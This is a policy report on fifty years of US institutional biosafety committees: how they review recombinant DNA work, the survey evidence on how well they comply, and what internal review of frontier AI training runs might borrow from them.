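# Institutional biosafety committees as a precedent for internal review of frontier AI training runs

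## What a biosafety committee is and how it reviews an experiment

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is a group of scientists, safety staff and outside members that a research institution appoints to review its biologically hazardous experiments. Since 1976, American institutions that do federally funded recombinant DNA research (work with DNA that scientists have joined from different sources) have had to keep such a committee, and the riskier experiments cannot start until it approves them. AI companies now use internal bodies in a similar way. This report examines what a company's review of its own AI training runs can learn from fifty years of biosafety committees.

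A training run is the long computation that gives an AI model its abilities. A frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, may gain dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The developer (the company that trains the model) cannot be sure in advance whether it will. Several developers therefore have an internal review body, which assesses the risk and advises or decides on training, internal use or release. Biosafety committees are an older example of this arrangement, in which the institution that wants the work done also appoints the people who judge whether it is safe.

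### From a scientists' letter to a condition of funding

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other researchers at Stanford University developed a technique for inserting foreign DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. It worried some of the people best placed to use it, many of whom were biochemists with less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. On July 26, 1974, a committee under Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to voluntarily hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already carry, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter also urged caution, but not a halt, in joining animal DNA to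 plasmids, because many types of animal DNA contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. The committee wanted a meeting to work out how large the risks were.

Berg chaired that meeting, which took place in 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. Some people had wanted laboratory technicians, custodians and other members of the public to attend. Most participants were senior scientists, along with a few lawyers and public officials, according to *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a 2022 investigation by the online science magazine Undark. The participants agreed that experimenters should build containment into the design of an experiment, and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, had formed a Recombinant DNA Advisory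 Committee in 1974. In 1976 that committee published the NIH Guidelines, which required funded institutions to set up biosafety committees, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

The Guidelines are a condition of NIH funding and do not have the force of law, as their framers intended. The official summary of Asilomar did not contain the word "regulation", and the historian of science Susan Wright, quoted in Undark, wrote that "in essence, the goal was self-governance". Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed a bill to let an independent commission regulate genetic engineering, but by Wright's account the major scientific organisations rallied to defeat it.

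People still disagree about whether that was a good outcome. *Pathogen Security* counts it as a success because scientists acted early, avoided restrictive legislation, and got rules that NIH can update as judgments of risk change. In 1976, at a packed city council hearing on Harvard's plan for a new virus and genetics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, councilmember David Clem objected to relying on "one agency with a vested interest to initiate, fund, and encourage research" to regulate that research as well. Cambridge later passed its own biosafety regulations, which made compliance with the NIH standards enforceable in the city. Few other municipalities did the same.

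NIH started with strict rules and then loosened them. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how NIH exempted some types of experiment, cut duplicate reviews and decentralised the administration through the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that by 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proven generally safe and the fear of an accidental release had faded. This is good evidence about the safety of recombinant DNA but much weaker evidence about how well the committees worked, because harmless experiments would have caused no harm whoever reviewed them.

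### Who sits on a committee, and which experiments reach it

The current version of the Guidelines dates from April 2024. It applies to any institution that receives NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). One such grant puts all the institution's recombinant work under the Guidelines, including projects that NIH does not fund, as NIH's terms for grantees also state in *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for other recombinant research there, or require its own approval for some or all of the institution's recombinant projects. Because NIH funds so much research, nearly every American research university has a committee, as do many biotechnology companies and hospitals. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review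 Committee* (Jordan, 2019) reports 1,362 registered committees as of September 2019.

A committee needs at least five members, who together must know recombinant DNA technology and be able to assess its risks to public health and the environment. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and environmental protection; NIH gives local health officials as an example. An institution that works at the two strictest containment levels, grows cultures of more than 10 litres or uses gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows) must also appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and sits on the committee. NIH recommends, but does not require, including a member of the laboratory's technical staff. Members may not help review a project that they work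 on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions.

Review starts with the organism. NIH sorts agents into four risk groups by their effect on healthy adults. Risk Group 1 agents are not associated with disease. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which a treatment or vaccine may exist, and Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually neither.

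Containment levels describe the laboratory and run from BSL-1 to BSL-4 (shortened to BL in the Guidelines). Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features, from an open bench at BSL-1 to full-body suits or sealed cabinets at BSL-4. Scientists can also add a biological barrier by designing the virus or plasmid that carries the new DNA so that it is far less likely to survive or spread outside the laboratory.

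A Risk Group 3 agent usually requires BSL-3, but the two scales measure different things. Scientists may culture dengue viruses, which are in Risk Group 2, at BSL-2, but NIH recommends a higher level for injecting the same viruses into animals. Constructs that contain sequences from several sources are harder to assess. NIH suggests starting from the most dangerous source and assuming that every sequence will function as it did in its original host. The investigator and the committee also have to consider that the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts.

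How much review an experiment needs depends on which of six categories it falls into.

| Section of the Guidelines | Who must approve before work starts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| III-A | The committee and the NIH Director, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, where this could make a disease harder to control |
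| III-B | The committee and NIH's Office of Science Policy | Cloning genes for toxins that kill at under 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight |
| III-C | The committee, alongside all other authorisations that apply | Transferring recombinant DNA into human research participants |
| III-D | The committee | Inserting DNA into Risk Group 2, 3 or 4 agents; growing more than 10 litres of culture |
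| III-E | Nobody; the investigator notifies the committee at the start, and it reviews the work afterwards | Experiments built entirely from harmless microbes, at BSL-1 |
| III-F | Nobody; the work is exempt | DNA that is not in any cell or virus and cannot get into one |

The committee can approve familiar work itself. If the Guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, however, the committee may not authorise it until NIH, the funder, has set a containment requirement.

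A biosafety committee decides whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely. NIH asks it to assess the containment, facilities, procedures and people involved, and to approve projects that conform with the Guidelines. Its review does not cover whether anyone should do the experiment at all, given what others might do with the results. American policy took up that question much later and assigned it to separate procedures.

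### One request, step by step

A reporter for Undark attended a meeting of the biosafety committee at NYU Langone Health, a hospital and medical school in New York. A laboratory there wanted to start working with a strain of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, that was adapted to infect mice, and the committee had to consider whether the laboratory's safety protocols were appropriate. The article gives no other details about the request. To show how the rules would apply, we have invented three: scientists made the strain by genetic engineering, the laboratory planned to infect live mice, and the committee treated the virus as Risk Group 3. With those details, the request falls under Section III-D, and the work cannot start until the committee approves it.

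Under NIH rules, the principal investigator, the scientist who runs the project, starts the process by making an initial risk assessment, proposing a containment level and filing a signed registration document. The document must state where the DNA comes from, what the inserted sequences are, which host and carrier the laboratory will use, which foreign protein (if any) it will try to produce, and under what containment. Although this list is short, the protocols that reached Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, ran 50 to 100 pages each.

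Adelman told Undark that, as chair, he worked through each protocol with the university's biosafety staff and assigned it to members with relevant expertise. When nobody on campus knew the pathogen or the method, he found a reviewer at another institution. Other committees may work differently, since institutions have considerable freedom to set their own procedures.

For the mouse-adapted virus, the reviewers would start from Risk Group 3, and therefore BSL-3, for both the cell cultures and the animals. Then they would ask what the adaptation had changed. Under the Guidelines, a committee should consider a higher level for a strain known to be more hazardous than its parent, and it may accept a lower one for a strain that has irreversibly lost known virulence factors. Mouse adaptation fits neither description well. It lets the virus infect more kinds of animals, which could matter a good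 deal if a mouse escaped, and it may or may not make the virus more dangerous to people. The reviewers cannot look up the answer in a table, and NIH itself calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

The committee can ask for more containment than the Guidelines specify, but with few exceptions it needs NIH's agreement to accept less.

Then the members meet. At Virginia Tech, they considered the researcher's experience, the laboratory space and the staff's training. Undark also observed meetings at New York Medical College and Columbia University. At New York Medical College, members debated whether a study with adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use as carriers, belonged in a BSL-1 or a BSL-2 facility. At Columbia, a laboratory wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. A community member with a background in clinical research, who held one of the seats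 that NIH reserves for outsiders, asked whether the laboratory had sufficient procedures to stop the two from mingling.

The committee votes after the discussion. One member, or a few, cannot currently approve research on the committee's behalf, although NIH (2026) has proposed to allow this for some lower-risk classes of work. The minutes record the result in a fairly fixed form. For a study of human gene transfer in November 2025, the minutes of Mount Sinai (2025), a New York medical school, list the highest risk group (2), the containment level (BSL-1), the section of the Guidelines, a finding of no deficiencies in the training records, and a vote of eight in favour with no conflicts of interest. Under "risk assessment discussion" the entry is "No biosafety concerns." NYU Langone's minutes from June 2025, posted online by NYU (2025), record a recommendation of BSL-1 for handling another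 gene therapy and then reproduce the relevant passage of the Guidelines. Readers can use entries like these to check that a study was assigned the right category and level, but can learn much less about why the members agreed.

If the committee approves the experiment, the investigator must give the staff the protocols that describe the hazards, train them in the precautions and in what to do after an accident, and supervise how they work. Some places also require a second approval. In Boston, a committee convened by the city's Public Health Commission must separately approve all BSL-3 and BSL-4 research. According to minutes of a May 2020 meeting posted by Boston University (2021), the commission had asked for a protocol to include information about an already approved procedure, and the university made the change administratively and told its biosafety committee.

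Investigators must also get approval for changes to a registered project, and some of a committee's most consequential decisions concern these amendments. In December 2025, six people met by video at Rockefeller University, outside the committee's regular schedule, to consider an amendment to a project the committee had already registered. The investigator wanted to add fragments of the SARS-CoV-2 genome and methods for assembling them into the full-length genome (Rockefeller University, 2026). A reader could not have predicted this from the title of the original registration alone.

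Accidents are reported to both the committee and NIH. Institutions have 30 days to report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses, but NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* sets faster rules for exposures. It requires an immediate report for an overt exposure at BSL-2 and for even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4, so if one of the mice in the invented version of the NYU case bit through a researcher's glove, the laboratory could not wait to see whether the researcher fell ill. The committee's follow-up can be mundane. After a splash reached someone's nasal membrane at Boston University in March 2020, members wanted to know whether the committee had approved the work. Safety staff reported in May that an approved protocol covered both the material and the person.

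### What the rules leave out

The requirement for review depended mostly on the first of the three assumptions, that scientists had engineered the strain. Virologists can also adapt a virus to mice by the older method of passing it from one animal to the next until it grows well. A strain made this way from a natural isolate contains no recombinant DNA, so the Guidelines would not have required NYU Langone's committee to review it, even though the two strains could be equally dangerous. The Guidelines base the requirement on the technique because that is what frightened people in 1974.

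The Guidelines also don't cover wild-type pathogens, meaning those that nobody has modified, so a laboratory can grow a lethal one without any approval under them. Most committees do review other dangerous work of this kind, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, but NIH does not require them to, so review depends on the institution. The draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would cover wild-type human pathogens.

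Whether a laboratory must have a committee also depends on its funding. A privately funded laboratory with no NIH support for recombinant work has no duty to keep one, and NIH can only encourage it to comply voluntarily. Some do, and Boston and Cambridge require everyone who does recombinant DNA research within the city to have a committee, regardless of funding. Elsewhere the main safeguard is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires anyone who possesses a listed dangerous pathogen or toxin to register with the government and accept inspections and FBI background checks. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) notes that this program binds all users of the listed agents, while the NIH Guidelines and the federal policies on dual-use research apply only to bodies with federal funding. But the list names agents already known to be dangerous, and it is poor at catching a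 pathogen that someone might engineer to be worse. A privately funded team that enhances an unlisted virus could therefore be subject to neither the Select Agent Program nor the NIH Guidelines.

The funding trigger is the harder of the two to apply to AI, because frontier developers train mostly on private money. A rule that applied only to recipients of research grants would miss nearly all of them.

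### Who has already carried biosafety practice over to AI

Writers on AI have been borrowing from biosafety since at least 2019, and they have taken quite different parts of it.

Jordan, a scholar of public administration then at Virginia Tech, used the biosafety committee itself as a model for reviewing AI research. She argued that earlier authors had called for AI review boards without specifying who should sit on them, whether they should be local or national, whether they could stop research, or who would be responsible for a failure. She compared the three kinds of committee that American universities already run, for human subjects, for animals and for biosafety. Her proposed AI research review committee follows the structure of the biosafety committee, with features from the other two that help to fit the depth of review to the risk. Her proposal covered AI research in general, from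 language processing to hypothetical superintelligence, and she wrote it before an individual company's training run had become the obvious thing to review.

AI developers have borrowed more from biosafety's containment levels than from its committees. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASL), graded sets of safeguards that tighten as models become more dangerous. You On AI Field Guide's *Biosafety Levels*, a secondary source, describes the four biosafety levels as the direct model for the ASLs, and the names are similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50 percent for how precisely it had defined containment at each threshold. The version of the policy it assessed had detailed requirements in six categories for ASL-2, but described ASL-3, the level Anthropic was applying to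 its latest models, mostly through high-level outcomes and examples. NIH spends some fifteen pages of an appendix on physical containment levels that are the same for every institution, whereas a developer that writes its own levels can change them.

An online essay, *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, suggests stricter standards for working with riskier AI models, perhaps with a scoring system to assign each model a level. (BMBL is the federal health agencies' handbook of laboratory biosafety.) *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) applies the same idea to the biological data that developers might train on, which it would grade by Biosecurity Data Level. Its proposal comes closer than the others to containing a training run. Developers would train on the most hazardous data only inside a trusted research environment, a secure facility where people can analyse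 sensitive data without taking it away. They could not export the raw weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Such environments already work for other kinds of analysis, but the paper acknowledges that those examples don't involve large-scale AI training, which may need special computing clusters or partnerships with the big cloud companies.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, look beyond the committees to the Select Agent Program, which has legal force. They see it as a precedent for licensing AI developers at the research stage, before any product exists, and only for high-risk work. Their evidence that the programme has an effect is concrete but limited. By 2016 it had suspended or revoked the registration of about 10 entities, when about 300 were registered, and by late 2021 it had prevented about 10 potentially hazardous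 experiments. These figures show that federal inspectors will act against a laboratory, but the number of accidents they averted is unknown. They also think that the programme's checklists handle novel risks badly, and that AI rules would need case-by-case risk assessment as well, possibly with slower development until such assessments become reliable.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company. In April 2025 Apollo judged that governance of internal deployment seemed to be absent. For ideas on how to govern it, Apollo looked to the rules for biological agents and toxins and those for new chemicals and pesticides. It found that these rules commonly combine risk evaluation and oversight with targeted disclosure of safety information and limits on who inside the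 organisation may have access. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* has a different purpose. It proposes strengthening biosafety where biologists use AI, for instance with an incident registry and stop conditions for automated laboratories, and does not address training runs.

Most of this writing draws on the rules of biosafety rather than on how people apply them in practice. Hadshar also interviewed experts for *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*, a review of about 40 hours' work that she did in 2023 for a project on AI standards. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) recommended that machine-learning researchers look at biosafety's written procedures, safety officers, training and building design. It also warned that the existence of a norm in another field does not mean that people there follow it widely or that it does any good,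 and it left others to check both points.

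## How consistently committees reviewed the work

A few people have checked whether biosafety committees followed the rules, mostly by asking the committees themselves. Review can fail because a researcher starts an experiment without submitting it, the committee reviews a submission badly, or nobody checks that the laboratory keeps to what the committee approved. There is good evidence that some work never reached a committee, weaker evidence that many committees reviewed work badly, and very little evidence about what laboratories did after approval.

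### The surveys

The oldest and most detailed figures come from a survey by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In May 1987 GAO sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH. GAO's *Biotechnology Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) reports answers from 261 of them (84 percent). Of those, 205 chaired what GAO called public-sector committees, mostly at universities, and 56 chaired committees at companies, most of which followed the NIH Guidelines voluntarily.

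GAO concluded that both groups generally complied. The companies did better, with 73 percent of their committees having adopted emergency plans for laboratory accidents, compared with 41 percent in the public sector. But GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee. Companies that volunteer for oversight are probably more careful than those that don't, so we can't infer much from the survey about how a typical company behaved.

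A group of researchers found further problems when it surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, according to Undark. Many of the committees that responded did not train their members, and many conducted expedited reviews without the full committee's input. Both practices broke NIH's requirements. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that a committee reviewed relevant experiments.

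Undark does not say how many committees responded or what number it meant by "many". Nearly 30 institutions would be alarming out of 60, but less so out of 400. Still, these institutions were admitting to breaches of their own funder's rules, and they had little apparent reason to invent them. If the worst-run committees were the least likely to answer a survey, the true number was higher.

Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute, reached harsher conclusions after analysing four to five years of survey data from hundreds of research institutions. She presented the results at Stanford University in February 2008. The abstract of her talk, CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), reports "serious ongoing problems" in how committees followed the Guidelines and calls for immediate improvement or replacement of the whole system, but it contains no figures. Race had also compiled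 data on high-containment laboratories with the Sunshine Project, a bioweapons watchdog group whose founder, Edward Hammond, had asked hundreds of committees for their minutes. Her conclusions and Hammond's may therefore rest partly on the same information, so counting them as two separate findings would be a mistake.

*The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs* (Johnson and Dobos, 2019) reports another national survey, which compared the structure and resources of biosafety committees with those of the two other review committees that research institutions usually run, for animal research and for human subjects. In the survey, 57 percent of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86 percent for the animal research committee and 85 percent for the human subjects committee.

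Nearly all of this work relies on accounts from the people who ran the committees. They may overstate how well their committees performed, although GAO promised confidentiality to encourage candour. They also cannot report what they never found out, which matters most for experiments that nobody submitted for review.

### Work that never reached a committee

GAO asked committee chairs how likely it was that someone at their institution could do non-exempt recombinant research, which required approval, without the committee reviewing it first. Thirty-five percent of public-sector chairs and 26 percent of company chairs thought it at least somewhat likely, though only 7 percent of public-sector chairs called it very likely. The chairs were guessing, but they were best placed to know how well their own notification systems worked.

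GAO also checked what the chairs knew against an earlier study, which had identified 25 universities where, in 1984, at least one researcher was contemplating a release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment within five years. Such a release needed committee review. In 1987 the chairs at 16 of those universities said that their committees had reviewed no such proposals and expected none in the next two years. Some of the researchers had probably dropped their plans, but many of the chairs had apparently never heard about the plans.

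Gary Strobel, a professor at Montana State University, had not dropped his plans to test whether a modified bacterium could protect elm trees against Dutch elm disease. In June 1987 an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told him that he needed the agency's approval before he started. He went ahead on June 18, using 14 elms on campus. On July 13 he wrote to the university's biosafety committee to ask for a review. It later emerged that he had done similar experiments in four states, starting as early as 1983.

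The committee's chair had tried to find out about work like this by writing to every department to ask about projects with recombinant infectious agents, but Strobel had not replied. The chair told GAO that the committee could learn of a researcher's intentions only if someone informed it directly. Montana State had not officially set up the committee until December 1986, after several years of recombinant research on campus. The chair and an administrator both described the university as "lethargic" about setting it up.

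Strobel, who did not want the review to interfere with his field-testing schedule, at first called his experiment an act of civil disobedience. He later admitted that he had been wrong. The university's president reprimanded him, and EPA told him that he would need a cosponsor and prior committee review for any new application. An EPA official acknowledged that these sanctions were mild but said the agency could do nothing more.

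The committee eventually decided that the bacterium probably contained no recombinant DNA, in which case only EPA's rules applied, so Strobel may not have breached the NIH Guidelines. The case still shows a weakness in the system, because Strobel had made that judgment by himself before anyone on the committee knew it was needed. The chair worried that if researchers could skip review whenever the risk was low, each of them would end up deciding which experiments needed it.

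The problem continued after the 1980s. NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape* (2001), the summary of a policy conference, records a talk by Louis Kirchhoff, a professor of medicine at the University of Iowa. He said that getting investigators to report fully on their activities was a major challenge for committees, and that compliance tended to be worse for recombinant DNA than for areas such as radioactive materials. The nearly 30 institutions without a formal process in 2010 fit the same pattern. Different people over more than twenty years agreed that some experiments escaped review, but none of these sources gives the share that did.

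### How committees handled what they received

A committee can also receive every protocol but give each one little attention. In 1987 a quarter of public-sector chairs said that their full committee had not met to discuss recombinant research in the previous two years. A lack of such research explains some of these cases, but fewer than half, because 90 percent of the public-sector institutions had done recombinant research in that period.

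Many committees decided on some proposals without meeting. Only 32 percent of the public-sector chairs who answered the question said they always used full committee meetings for non-exempt proposals, and 44 percent said the chair decided alone at least occasionally. Other committees voted by post or telephone. The expedited reviews that researchers found in the 2000s seem to continue this practice.

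Quick reviews may have done little harm if the committees limited them to routine work. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety specialists, has asked NIH to make lighter review official. Under its proposal, a biosafety officer could clear low-risk cloning, a few designated committee members could approve familiar work with Risk Group 2 agents, and the full committee would concentrate on Risk Groups 3 and 4 and on novel procedures. A committee that sorted its work this way in 2007 would have broken the rules but might still have protected people well. The published survey findings don't show which projects got quick reviews, so we can't tell whether committees did this.

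The lack of training is harder to excuse, because much of a committee's job requires judgment that the tables in the Guidelines can't replace. An untrained member may not know which questions to ask.

Staffing probably matters too. Johnson and Dobos found that biosafety committees had less support than their sister committees, but they were measuring resources, and a well-run committee at a small college may not need a full-time employee. There is some evidence from animal research that workload affects review. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a Canadian study that interviewed 28 members of animal care committees at four universities. The study found a bias towards institutional or scientific interests and concluded that heavy workloads may influence how members review protocols. It was a small study of a different kind of committee in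 another country, but American animal committees are better staffed than biosafety committees, so workload probably affects biosafety committees too.

### Virginia Tech before and after

Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who later chaired Virginia Tech's committee, joined it in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH determined that the committee was not functioning properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman told Undark that the committee "wasn't really reviewing things well" at that point, and that investigators were used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping."

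Under Adelman, expert members read each protocol before the committee discussed it, and researchers took time to adapt. While still seeking tenure, he sometimes had to tell senior colleagues that their work fell short, and these conversations could become confrontational. He became convinced that committees can be effective if they have a dedicated chair and strong support from the university.

The university's later records suggest that the changes lasted. Virginia Tech's (2018) governance rules list seven roles that the committee must fill where the university's research calls for them, and three more that NIH recommends. Virginia Tech's *Oct. 14, 2025 Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) show more than a dozen members present, including virologists, parasitologists, an entomologist, separate experts on plant and animal containment, and a local member with no tie to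 the university. A committee with this range of expertise can at least understand most of what researchers send it.

Undark's account doesn't report what the re-evaluation found, so we can't learn much from it about how much a careful review adds. If the members found dangerous experiments in the wrong laboratories, the earlier rubber-stamping had put people at risk, but if they changed almost nothing, the old committee had neglected its duty while approving work that was safe anyway.

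It is also unclear how many other committees were in the same state. NIH does not audit committees to see whether they function, so the ones it has corrected are not a random sample. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programmes are rare in her experience, because an institution has too much to lose from one. Her experience may be skewed, since institutions that pay for biosafety advice are likely to be the ones that care about biosafety. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of American biosafety policy, calls the system "very uneven", though he says the Rutgers committee, on which he has sat for 20 years, works well. Johnson and Ebright disagree about how common bad committees are, and the surveys are too limited to settle the question.

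### How often committees refused

GAO also asked how often committees approved, changed or refused the recombinant DNA proposals they reviewed in the previous 12 months. The table shows the answers from public-sector chairs.

| Decision | More than half of the time | About half of the time | Some of the time | Rarely if ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved without changes | 81% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
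| Approved with changes | 7% | 15% | 51% | 26% |
| Refused | 0% | 0% | 7% | 93% |

Company committees refused even less often, with 98 percent of their chairs saying they did so "rarely if ever". At 95 percent of public-sector institutions, no investigator had objected to how their work was classified in the previous two years.

This looks like rubber-stamping, and Adelman was not the only insider to use the phrase. Mark Wheelis, a microbiologist at the University of California, Davis, said committees would have to become a "critical, authoritative review board rather than a rubber stamp" before they could also take on biosecurity, according to a news report reproduced on the activist website GMWatch (*Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities*, 2005).

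But a good committee might have produced similar numbers. Most of the work was low-risk, which gave committees little reason to refuse it. Two-thirds of public-sector chairs said that more than half of their institution's recombinant research took place at BSL-1, the lowest containment level. Committees also settle many problems before they vote. In GAO's survey, 84 percent of public-sector committees had used consultations between an investigator and a committee member to encourage compliance. If a researcher fixes a protocol after one of these consultations, it will appear in the statistics as an approval without changes.

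Recent minutes show that a committee can raise objections without refusing to approve a protocol. According to UMBC's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes from Quarterly Meeting* (2025), the university had approved every protocol from the previous meeting except one, which was waiting on a facilities requirement. Michigan State University's *January 2026 IBC Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) list a study of SARS-CoV-2 infection as "approved with edits". To improve safety, the committee recommended that the laboratory switch to a newer type of lentiviral vector, a modified virus that carries genes into cells. If the researchers followed this advice, the review may have done more good than many refusals do.

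Committees were more willing to refuse when the work was unfamiliar. Of the 261 committees in GAO's survey, 13 had received proposals since 1980 to release engineered organisms into the environment. Six of those 13 were public-sector committees. Two of the six had rejected at least one proposal, and two had referred a proposal to another body without deciding. The numbers are tiny, but some committees were clearly not approving everything automatically.

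Checking whether a low refusal rate reflects careful work would require comparing each protocol as first submitted with the version the committee approved, separately for low-risk and high-risk experiments. GAO broke its answers down only by public and private sector. Its figures also describe a much smaller system, since the number of registered committees had grown to about 450 by 2001 and to 1,362 by 2019. Votes should now be easier to count because NIH expects institutions to post approved minutes from every meeting held since June 1, 2025, according to a notice cited on Florida Atlantic University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* page. The changes that researchers made before a meeting would still be missing.

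### Whether two committees would decide alike

With hundreds of local committees, review could be strict in one place and lax in another even if every committee worked hard, and people who work in biosafety say this happens. In ABSA International's surveys of 2025 and 2026, one anonymous participant complained of "wildly" different interpretations of laboratory safety across states and types of institution, and the comment drew nine likes from other participants. Another participant wanted NIH to build an online tool that would set a minimum containment level from the properties of the agent, which would end what the participant called "negotiation" between scientists and management.

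Gillum and Vogel (2026), in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, reach a similar view. They draw on a national survey, interviews, workshops and a two-day meeting of biosafety professionals in March 2026. They blame broad, ambiguous and unstable rules, which institutions interpret differently in good faith. As a result, they think, committees and safety staff spend more effort on making decisions they can defend later and less on the actual risk. Participants in their project said the system works, but not as well as it could. The agreement between the two sources is less striking because Gillum is a past president of ABSA International.

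GAO's figures weakly suggest the same thing. Nineteen percent of public-sector chairs and 36 percent of company chairs said they had held more than a small portion of the research they reviewed to higher containment than the Guidelines specified. Companies may have been more cautious, or their experiments may have been different, since they were far more likely to grow organisms in large volumes.

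Public minutes have the same problem, because readers often could not tell from them why two committees had assigned different biosafety levels to similar-sounding studies. Michigan State's committee put its SARS-CoV-2 study at "BSL-2+", which usually means BSL-2 with some extra precautions. If another university's committee put a study with an almost identical title at BSL-3, the two committees might have disagreed about the danger, or one laboratory might have been growing live virus while the other handled something much safer.

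Measuring agreement requires sending the same protocol to several committees, without telling them that others have it, and comparing their answers. A survey that asks each chair about their own committee cannot replace this test. Without it, nobody can say whether an approval depended on the experiment or on the committee that reviewed it, or how often a project that one committee turned down would have passed at another. Some differences could be justified, because the Guidelines ask committees to consider local facilities and staff, and a decision that is sound at one university could be reckless at another.

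### After approval

Laboratories spend months or years carrying out a plan after a committee approves it. In 1987 GAO asked committee chairs who was most responsible for periodically reviewing the laboratories. At public-sector institutions, 43 percent of chairs named the committee, 34 percent the health and safety unit, and 11 percent the investigators or project managers. Nine percent said their institution had designated nobody. Over the previous two years, 61 percent of public-sector committees and 82 percent of company committees had used laboratory inspections to encourage compliance, and 5 percent of each had suspended an approval.

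Most committees had someone inspecting laboratories, at least formally. The survey did not measure how often inspectors found a laboratory doing work its committee had not approved, so it does not show whether laboratories followed the conditions of their approval.

Gillum and Vogel think that this stage is the least structured part of the system. Researchers adjust, repeat and scale up their experiments, staff come and go, and equipment changes, all within the scope of an approved protocol. Small changes can add up to work that differs from what the committee had in mind when it voted. Gillum and Vogel say that many settings have few ways to verify that the work still matches the approval. They also report that biosafety staff sometimes soften or delay a warning because they fear for their standing in the institution. This is testimony from practitioners, without counts, but there is little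 if any better evidence on this stage.

The way institutions are organised may add to the problem. Johnson and Dobos found that at most institutions, biosafety officers report to a different administrative unit from the one that houses the committee. The people who visit the laboratories can therefore work in a different part of the university from the people who set the conditions, and news of a change has to pass between them. After the splash at Boston University in 2020, members had to ask whether their committee had approved the work, which they could have learned beforehand from a routine check.

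## Committee membership and conflicts of interest

Most members of a biosafety committee work for the institution whose research they review, and the institution gains money and standing from that research. Members also judge colleagues, some of whom may later decide on their promotion. Some institutions hire a company to run the committee, so the company reviews its customer's work. NIH oversees the system and also funds much of the research. The rules address these conflicts mainly by reserving seats for outsiders and barring members from reviewing their own projects.

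### Who has sat on the committees

NIH's director said in 1976 that a committee's members needed enough experience, expertise and diversity "to ensure respect for its advice and counsel." The two outside members were meant to be local citizens or nonscientists, who might raise points the scientists would not. But NIH recalled in 2001 that faculty and university officials had made up the majority of a typical early committee.

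For its 1987 study, GAO examined the membership records committees had filed with NIH and asked chairs what kinds of members they wanted. Over 90 percent of committees had their two outsiders, but most of these outsiders had backgrounds in genetic engineering, which chairs considered the least useful background for an outside member. Chairs most wanted outsiders from public health, and only about a quarter of committees had one. Forty-five percent of chairs thought it important to have an ecologist among the insiders, but only one committee had one. GAO also compared 30 committees with their own 1978 records and found a wider range of disciplines, though the newcomers were mostly other kinds of scientists.

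Committees may appoint people with technical backgrounds partly because the paperwork is hard for anyone else to read. Only 26 percent of public-sector chairs and 36 percent of company chairs said their committee required researchers to write submissions that nontechnical members could understand. A local teacher who receives a long protocol written for virologists can't contribute much, so appointing a retired microbiologist is easier.

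GAO also asked the chairs what outside members contributed.

| Statement about outside members | Public-sector chairs who called it true | Company chairs who called it true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They mention the community's concerns | 72% | 82% |
| They suggest worthwhile improvements to the review procedures | 67% | 81% |
| They promote impartial review of colleagues' proposals | 65% | 82% |
| They sometimes raise scientific issues that insiders would have missed | 42% | 63% |
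| They have contributed very little | 44% | 32% |

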